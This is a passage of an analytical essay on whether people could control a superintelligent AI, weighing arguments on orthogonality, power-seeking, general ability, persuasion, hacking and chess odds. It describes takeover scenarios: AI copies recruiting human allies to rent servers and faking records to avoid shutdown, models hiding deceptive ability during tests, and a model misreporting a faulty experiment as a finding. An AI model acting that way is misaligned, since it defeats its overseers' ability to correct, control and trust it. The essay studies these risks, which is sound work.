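Patients direct surgeons and ministers direct generals, but Hinton could answer that these people differ little in general intelligence. That is true of nearly all human examples. Where the difference is large, as between people and dogs, the less intelligent side didn't design or train the other. So hardly any cases closely resemble that of people and a superintelligent machine they built, and the rarity of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones is weaker evidence than it seems. In Hinton's exception, a baby gets its way because its mother cares what happens to it, which suggests that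 a lot depends on the machine's goals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, go furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't think they need to know how it would win to predict that it would. Yudkowsky has long compared the situation to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. The comparison shows that people aren't safe merely because they can't think of a way for the machine to beat them. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas the machine's makers start with almost all the money and equipment. The forecast also depends on the machine having goals that conflict with human survival.

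### Where its goals would come from

Pinker found the difference between intelligence and motivation reassuring, because a machine could be clever without wanting to dominate anyone, but the same difference alarms Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any *final goal*, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be superb at these and use them only to calculate the decimals of pi.

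Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could still pursue a pointless goal. He could appeal to David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he doesn't need Hume to be right, because a strong enough desire might override the machine's beliefs about what it should do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at working out how to satisfy it.

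The thesis is only about what is possible. In practice, a machine's goals depend on how its makers train it. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. Since then, developers have trained models on vast amounts of human writing, which makes his guess less convincing.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that training will leave some errors in a machine's goals. But a machine can have the wrong goals without being dangerous, for example if it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument holds only if the machine's goals are so wrong that it would accept permanent human disempowerment to get what it wants.

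In Russell's example of such a machine, people ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that machines able to understand human instructions are much less likely to make this sort of mistake.

Grace compares learning human values to learning to draw faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a program that has learned from photographs almost never does. Likewise, people who write down human values from memory may forget something essential that a machine might pick up from examples. If the machine gets close enough to human values, she says, its goals might differ from yours no more than another person's do.

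Both arguments have the same weakness as Pinker's about paper clips, since a machine can know what people want without wanting it. Yudkowsky's example, relayed in a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, is that many people know evolution shaped them to have descendants, but very few men respond by donating to sperm banks as often as they can. GPT-4o's refusal shows that it knows the right answer, but is weaker evidence about what a more capable machine would do. Faces are also easier to check than goals, because anyone can see a missing nose. Grace accepts that a machine might only pretend to have the intended values, and that its real ones could then be almost anything.

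Small differences in values may matter more when the machine is powerful. AI Impacts summarises an argument that people who broadly agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that the others would find catastrophic. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the x-risk argument avoids them. They think current methods of giving AI the intended goals are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

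Grace also doubts that useful machines need to pursue goals single-mindedly. She imagines a system that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It would reliably leave the house tidy, but it would never look for strange new ways to do so, such as buying the house next door. Employers often prefer workers like this. However, such a system would not be generally superior, because research and planning largely consist of finding new ways to reach a goal. Her point works better as a reason for companies not to build a generally superior machine when a simpler one will do.

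### Reasons to seek power

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals. He lists survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. This reasoning applies even to agents without a survival instinct. Russell's example is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, which Tarsney (2025) repeats in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

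A modest goal doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. If another check would raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, it will check again, because it has no competing goal, and it will gather resources for more checks. Drexler's example of a report due by Friday is different if the machine's goals also include meeting the deadline and staying within budget, because further checking takes time and money.

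Thorstad objects that an agent may have a reason to want something without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Grace argues that ruling the universe might help her find romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. She accepts that a takeover might be easier for a machine, and asks whether it would be so much easier that it became the best plan for most goals.

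In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that most goals favour power. They defined an agent's power in a situation *s* as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted as well as possible, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Roughly, their theorem is that a situation with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the outcomes.

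Switching a machine off leaves it with a single outcome. Suppose it could reach nine others by staying on, and we assign ten different values to the ten outcomes at random. Being off will be the best outcome only one time in ten, so most such machines would avoid being switched off.

Thorstad answers that real machines don't get their goals by shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he is likely to become one. He also shows that counting outcomes can give strange results. Suppose designers replace the single off state with ninety harmless ones, such as counting different sheep, and that a machine can move among these states but never leave them. By the same method, the best of the ninety-nine outcomes is among the sheep ten times out of eleven. If the method is sound, designers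 have an easy way to make machines harmless. If it fails because a sensible machine would see that all the sheep are much the same, we can also learn little from it about the original off switch.

Tarsney proves that power is in some cases useful to agents with randomly chosen goals, but also that it is often unclear which of two options gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should take A, which guarantees an outcome it is happy with, whereas B gives it only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that wants just one outcome should take B, because its chance is then 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which option an agent would choose without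 knowing its goals.

This problem largely disappears when near-absolute power is available, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about the one it likes best. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts little about machines in a world with many strong rivals, and more about a machine with a good chance of dominating everyone. Even that machine might not try if it expected to do very well anyway or stood to lose too much by trying. Its motives therefore depend partly on its makers' defences, since most goals give it less reason to try when those defences are strong.

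### Karnofsky's copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that machines could defeat humanity without being better than the best people at anything. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its makers could run.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a short time. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that a human-level model arrives around 2036, and that it takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 a second to run. The computation that trained it could therefore run one copy for:

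10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years. The makers could instead run about 300 million copies for one year each. That number equals around 6% of the world's five billion working-age people and is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces.

If the makers trained the model over a year, they would already have the hardware to run all 300 million copies at once. If they trained it in three months, they would have four times as much hardware, enough for more than a billion. But the number depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs to run. Karnofsky's figure for this is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and replacing it with hers would reduce 300 million copies to 30 million. He says that using her central figures throughout would increase the total, because the model would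 also take more computation to train.

The number of copies would matter only if they worked together against people. Karnofsky assumes that people, for some reason, keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the systems' motives for another occasion, and whether copies would cooperate is a separate question.

The AI copies would also need access to the world outside their makers' data centres. Karnofsky expects companies to provide much of it by using AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons. To avoid being shut down, the copies might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or fake records to make it look as if they were working for their owners. Both methods become riskier as more copies take part, because any one of them could ruin the plan by revealing it to people.

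Grace's objection about the Manhattan Project largely doesn't apply to this argument, because 300 million capable workers are more like a society than an individual. Grace agrees that the total amount of machine labour matters. She thinks all AI systems together probably couldn't take over if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. She would also want to know how much of that labour went towards the machines' own aims, since their owners would have most of them working on something else.

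Her broadest objection is that similar reasoning seems to imply that corporations are a threat too. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and do things that no individual could, yet people mostly keep the harm within limits. But a corporation can plan or persuade only through its staff, who can refuse, resign or go to the police. A company run entirely by Karnofsky's copies would have no human staff to restrain it.

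### What needs evidence

Some of the premises, including the first, are true by definition. People must recognise a danger before they can deliberately switch it off. The orthogonality thesis and the claim that resources would help with many different goals are also mainly conceptual. If both are right, a machine could be far more able than its makers and also opposed to them.

Whether the makers' advantages would run out is an empirical question. A better planner has an edge over a worse one, but we can't infer from that how large an edge would make up for having no property, no legal rights and billions of potential opponents. The claim that one superpower leads to the others also needs evidence about how much time and data a machine would require and how visible its efforts would be.

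It also takes evidence to find out what goals training produces and how far a machine would go to achieve them. Tests can help, though Bostrom warns that a machine might cooperate only until it expected to do better by turning on people. Karnofsky's division is correct, but his numbers are forecasts and the shared aim is an assumption.

Grace thinks enough of these uncertainties could turn out badly for the risk to be a reasonable concern, but she sees no way to conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. MIRI expects that building superintelligence with present methods would cause human extinction. They disagree mostly about what training would produce and how well people could defend themselves, so definitions can't settle the disagreement.

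## Does superiority in one field bring superiority in others?

Bostrom thought that a machine with one superpower might use it to gain the others. If abilities transfer between fields, it may not have to, and the makers of a machine that proves theorems should expect it to be good at deceiving them too. If developers have to train each ability separately, they have some choice about which ones the machine gets.

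### Mental tests in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research that followed. Psychologists have found the same pattern in many populations and many sets of tests. They summarise it with a *general factor*, or *g*, a weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

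A small example shows where such percentages come from. Suppose that many people take three tests and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance 3. Then add up the three scores, giving each a weight of 1/√3 so that the squares of the weights sum to 1. The variance of this total is

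(1/3) × (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.6) = 2.2

The 3 comes from the tests themselves and the 6 from the three pairs, each counted twice. No other weights of the same size give a larger variance, so this total is the *first component*. It accounts for 2.2/3, or 73%, of the variance.

The percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on the correlations. With ten tests and the same correlations, the first component would account for 6.4/10, or 64%, of the variance. With three unrelated tests, it would still account for a third. So a high percentage is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

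The calculation doesn't explain why the tests correlate. Spearman suggested that every test draws on a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between the tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share 36 abilities on average, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. The first component will again account for about 73% of the variance, although no single ability produces it.

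Neither account implies that practising one task improves another. People with large houses tend to have expensive cars, because both cost money, but giving someone an expensive car doesn't enlarge their house. Similarly, vocabulary and arithmetic may go together partly because some children have better schools, but a child who memorises a dictionary won't learn arithmetic from it.

Intensive training can even break a correlation, so that a person's score on one task is no longer a guide to their ability on similar ones. In an experiment published in 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon had a student practise remembering strings of digits for more than 230 hours. His span rose from an ordinary seven digits to 79, but when they gave him letters instead, it fell back to about six. He was a keen runner and had learned to group digits as running times, which doesn't work with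 letters.

Skill in one field can come without skill in others, and narrow programs are an extreme case. A person who can beat a grandmaster at chess can almost certainly follow a street map. But the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

### What benchmark scores share

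Language models are much less narrow than chess programs, and researchers have looked for a general factor in them too. The models take the tests in place of people, and the tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of scored problems. Ilić and Gignac, whose 2024 study Krakauer cites, analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. They preferred to call it achievement, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to reason about new problems.

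Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, harder mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For these 19 models, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. With five tests, that requires an average correlation of nearly 0.9 between scores on different tests.

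Much of this agreement probably comes from mixing old models with new ones. Among children aged four to twelve, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are usually older and have had more schooling. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2023 at both mathematics and programming, even if its developers worked on the two separately.

Krakauer tried to deal with this by splitting the models into periods and using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models began to specialise once developers trained some of them to reason step by step. That may be right, but the last period contains only four models, and with so few, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Newer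 models also get nearly full marks on some of these tests, so their scores differ little.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, used newer and harder benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half of the variance in scores. Many models had not taken every test, so the analysis estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which can make the tests look more alike than they are. Models scored highly on a second, much weaker component if they were good at working as agents but poor at mathematics and at interpreting images. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

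In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation across categories may be this high because skills transfer, but also because developers care about most of these categories and the models again come from different years.

The *ADELE technical blog* reports that a 2023 analysis of language models found three factors rather than one, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts between studies partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. The benchmarks in these studies mostly measure knowledge, mathematics, programming and computer use. They barely measure persuasion or deception, which are important for control, so a general factor based on them can't show whether those abilities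 rise with the others.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

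The history of AI has examples that support each explanation. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many different language tasks. Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

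Newer models still show their developers' priorities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics. On the index for software engineering, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These differences are small compared with the 20 points on the main index between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and GPT-5, from 2025, so models of different generations differ far more than rival models of the same generation do.

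In a deep world, a company that builds a machine to be better at mathematics may unintentionally make it better at manipulating people too. In a contingent world, the machine would gain that ability only if the company trained it to manipulate people or to do something very similar. The company would then have more control over what it builds, but it might not use that control, because many jobs that companies want machines to do, such as selling and negotiating, involve influencing people.

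A machine can also gain broad ability without transfer between fields if engineers put many narrow abilities into it. Yampolskiy thought in 2020 that a system combining all existing programs would outperform any individual person on average, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Such a system would still need a way to decide which program to use and when, which is a kind of planning.

### Strange intelligence

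A number that ranks language models against each other fairly well may be of little use for comparing them with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of adding up abilities in different fields is arbitrary. For example, a machine might score 9 at mathematics and 3 at practical judgment, while a person scores 5 at both. The machine's average is higher than the person's (6 to 5) if the two fields count equally, but lower (4.5 to 5) if judgment counts three times as much as mathematics.

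They call AI *strange intelligence* because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the pattern familiar from people. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of *savant systems*, which far exceed people in some applications and fall far below them in others. Schneider puts chatbots such as ChatGPT in this class. These chatbots do many more things than a chess program, some of them much better than people, but they have struggled with tasks that most adults find easy, such as counting. She warns that anyone who expects a machine just like a human to come before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

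A bizarre mistake is poor evidence about a machine's other abilities. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that no person notices. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. They are equally cautious about successes. Current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but a high score doesn't show that a model has the wider abilities that a person with that score usually has.

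This is compatible with the factor analyses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, and models' scores on different benchmarks are fairly strongly correlated. One number can therefore be used to judge which of two models is likely to do better on a new benchmark, but not whether either could run a company.

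The prediction that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains is less convincing. A different design will probably have different weak points, but the machine could still be better than people at all of them. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people can't beat it at any kind of sum.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another single measure. A language model's *loss* on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next word, and its *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of that loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely words.

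OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports this loss over time for the company's base models, which are trained only for prediction, measured on OpenAI's own code. The evaluator METR calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure for a proposed limit on how capable AI systems may become.

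A language model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, could plausibly reflect its ability in many fields, because people write about almost everything they do. To predict the next line of a proof, a model needs some mathematics, and to predict the next line of a negotiation, it needs some understanding of people. If success in all these fields depends mainly on one ability, perplexity might track that ability.

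Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

Perplexity could barely reflect an important difference between two models. Suppose that one word in a 1,000-word text is the answer to a difficult problem, and that both models predict the other 999 equally well. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Their average losses per word differ by (ln 9)/1,000, or about 0.002. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has one of about 10.02, although the first usually solves the problem and the second usually fails.

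The objection about reinforcement learning is also strong. Trial and error can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting text, so developers who had reached the limit could keep improving their models this way. But gaming the limit is unlikely to have caused the acceleration METR found, since OpenAI was under no such limit when it trained those models.

Even on a better measure, equal increases in score might not be equal increases in intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. We can't tell from a ten-point rise in a machine's score how much harder the machine has become to control. It is more useful to look at the particular abilities that control depends on.

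### Forecasting

To plan well, an agent has to predict what will happen. Metaculus runs contests in which people and programs give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it.

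In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

The bots may overtake the professionals by a wide margin, or both teams may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict from public information. Nobody can forecast a fair coin toss better than by saying 50%. To take control, a machine would also have to predict how people would respond to its own actions while its opponents tried to surprise it, and Metaculus questions mostly don't test that.

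### Persuasion

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. He put theorem proving in the foothills and social interaction among the high peaks, which would flood later. Computers have not advanced in quite that order. Language models were more persuasive than ordinary people in experiments published in 2025, before they settled famous conjectures in 2026.

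Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4 in short online debates. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it did about as well as people.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues offered people money to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers, some right and some wrong. Quiz-takers accepted the human persuaders' answers about 60% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 68% of the time. The model was more persuasive than the people for both right and wrong answers.

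In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Persuasion depended more on deliberate training than on size, which fits the contingent world better than the deep one.

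The models in these experiments are old, so today's are probably more persuasive. But the human persuaders were not professionals, and the listeners had little to lose. Changing somebody's mind about a quiz question is much easier than getting a security engineer to hand over a password. However, a machine could try thousands of engineers and might need only one to agree.

### Breaking into computers

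Cybersecurity results are easier to interpret, because an attack either works or fails. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Working alone, it built attacks that succeeded against six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It started from patches, which are corrections for known flaws, that programmers had written but users had not yet received. A patch shows an attacker roughly where the flaw is, so this is easier than finding a new flaw.

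More capable models exist. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best downloadable model scored about the same in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100% for the model of that name on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

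Neither result compares the models with the best human hackers. A test like this may also leave out the security staff who would notice an intruder and cut the connection. A machine trying to escape its makers' control would have to break in, stay hidden and use its access, perhaps for months. Still, hacking is probably the field on Bostrom's list where a machine could do the most damage without being good at anything else.

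### Practical work

Taking control of anything large would also involve a lot of ordinary work, such as planning projects and noticing mistakes. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models 11 realistic tasks of this kind from their own organisation, including designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

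Epoch AI would have rejected each of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about those models. The models given these tasks generally did better on clearly defined ones, such as data analysis, than on ones that needed judgment. Hong and colleagues removed a twelfth kind of task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try.

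In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. About eleven tasks from a single employer are a small sample, but a gap that large suggests that a general factor leaves out much of what makes a model useful. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which would be a problem in a machine meant to improve itself.

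*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year while taking no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects towns were planning. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. This work would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had done it, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

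He also asked it to turn a famously difficult poetry course into an enjoyable website. The first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game in which visitors rang bells. The model could fix each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it did not notice any of them itself.

Models have been improving at long tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best score in July was 56% on MirrorCode, a test that lets a model work alone for weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. On OSWorld 2.0, where models operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

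### AI research

AI research is the superpower most likely to lead to the others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
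| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. But the mix of tasks changed over those months, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. If agents always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real agents surely improved, since OpenAI released much better models in that time, but the table can't show by how much.

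The agents' ability varies widely even within this one field. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Researchers OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

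Figures from Anthropic offer similar evidence. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. METR, an outside organization, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence METR found most informative.

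### What unevenness means for control

A machine's weaknesses protect its makers if it needs every ability at once. Suppose that taking control requires five steps, and that a machine has a 95% chance of success at each of the first four but only a 30% chance at the fifth. If the steps are independent and it gets one attempt, its chance of completing all five is

0.95^4 × 0.30 ≈ 0.24

If a later version has an 80% chance at the fifth step, its chance of completing all five steps is about 0.65. Its average score across the steps has risen only from 82% to 92%, so makers who watched the average would see a modest improvement while the danger nearly tripled. They would do better to watch the weakest necessary ability. That ability can also improve quickly, as it did in forecasting, where the professionals' 20-point lead of spring 2025 had almost disappeared by the summer of 2026.

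A machine may also be able to get around a weakness without overcoming it. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week would fill the gaps in the model's business well enough to try it for real. A machine with money could hire people to supply the judgment it lacked. It might also use another program for tasks it did badly.

A machine doesn't need a broad range of abilities to do some kinds of harm. One that can break into hospital computers may do serious damage even if it is bad at graphic design. As in Wiener's bottle factory, its makers could fail to stop it in time even if it had no control over them.

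Uneven ability also makes it harder for makers to judge what a model can do. An employer who sees a new accountant make childish mistakes in a report can reasonably guess that he isn't a brilliant fraudster, because these abilities tend to go together in people. That guess is much less safe with a language model. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery, yet it got full marks on a cybersecurity benchmark. Makers have to test directly whether such a model can deceive them, and a model that is good at deception may be able to hide that ability during the test.

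## How far does greater ability outweigh numbers and resources?

A machine that was better than its makers at deceiving people and breaking into computers would still start with much less than they have. They own the computers and the money, and could call on billions of other people. Nobody has seen such a contest, so nobody knows how much ability it would take to overcome that advantage. But capable people and programs have often faced opponents with greater numbers or resources, and there are figures for some of those contests.

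### Chess with pieces missing

Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to a much stronger chess program that has the same pieces as its opponent. Chess players can also play at *odds*, where the stronger player starts with less material. Odds games show roughly how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

Ratings measure the skill. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with a rating *d* points above an opponent's should score on average

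*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 gives 0.99.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* is an amateur's report of games against the chess program Stockfish 14, which started with pieces missing. Stockfish's estimated rating was 3,549 and the amateur's was about 1,100, so by the Elo formula the amateur would be expected to score about one point in 1.3 million games without a handicap. The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. Stockfish won two games and lost two when it started without two bishops, and it went about fifty games without a rook before its first loss.

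The amateur avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a bishop or knight 3, the amateur began the queen games with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the amateur had 27 against 18, or 50% more. With an extra queen, you can expect to beat a superior opponent. The amateur was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had argued that you can't expect to beat a superior opponent.

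Stockfish is a poor test, though, because its designers built it for even games. It picks moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, but a player who is losing needs the other side to make mistakes. Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for odds games. One reader of the amateur's report thought this severely undermined its main result.

In November 2025, these versions played a group of strong players in Jerusalem, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes. Most games began with Leela a rook down. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2,166, at least 90 minutes each, and prize money to play for. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, so it scored 22 points out of 31. Running the formula backwards gives a lead of

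400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

points, so Leela played like someone rated 2,321, even without the rook. According to Stockfish's analysis, nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%.

The time limit made a great difference. With three minutes each and two extra seconds a move, Leela started without one rook against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, whose average rating was 2,714. It scored 44½ out of 59, the result expected of a player rated 2,909. The longer time limit therefore helped the human side by nearly 600 rating points, although Leela moved at about the same speed at both time limits.

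Matches against individual grandmasters show the same pattern. The first two scores below come from Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, the next two from Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and the last from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
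| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Slow | 3½–4½ |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | Fast | 8½–½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Fast | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Fast | 9½–4½ |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Fast | 14–20 |

Caruana was ranked second in the world and Benjamin was a former American champion well past his peak, but only Benjamin won, because he had time to think.

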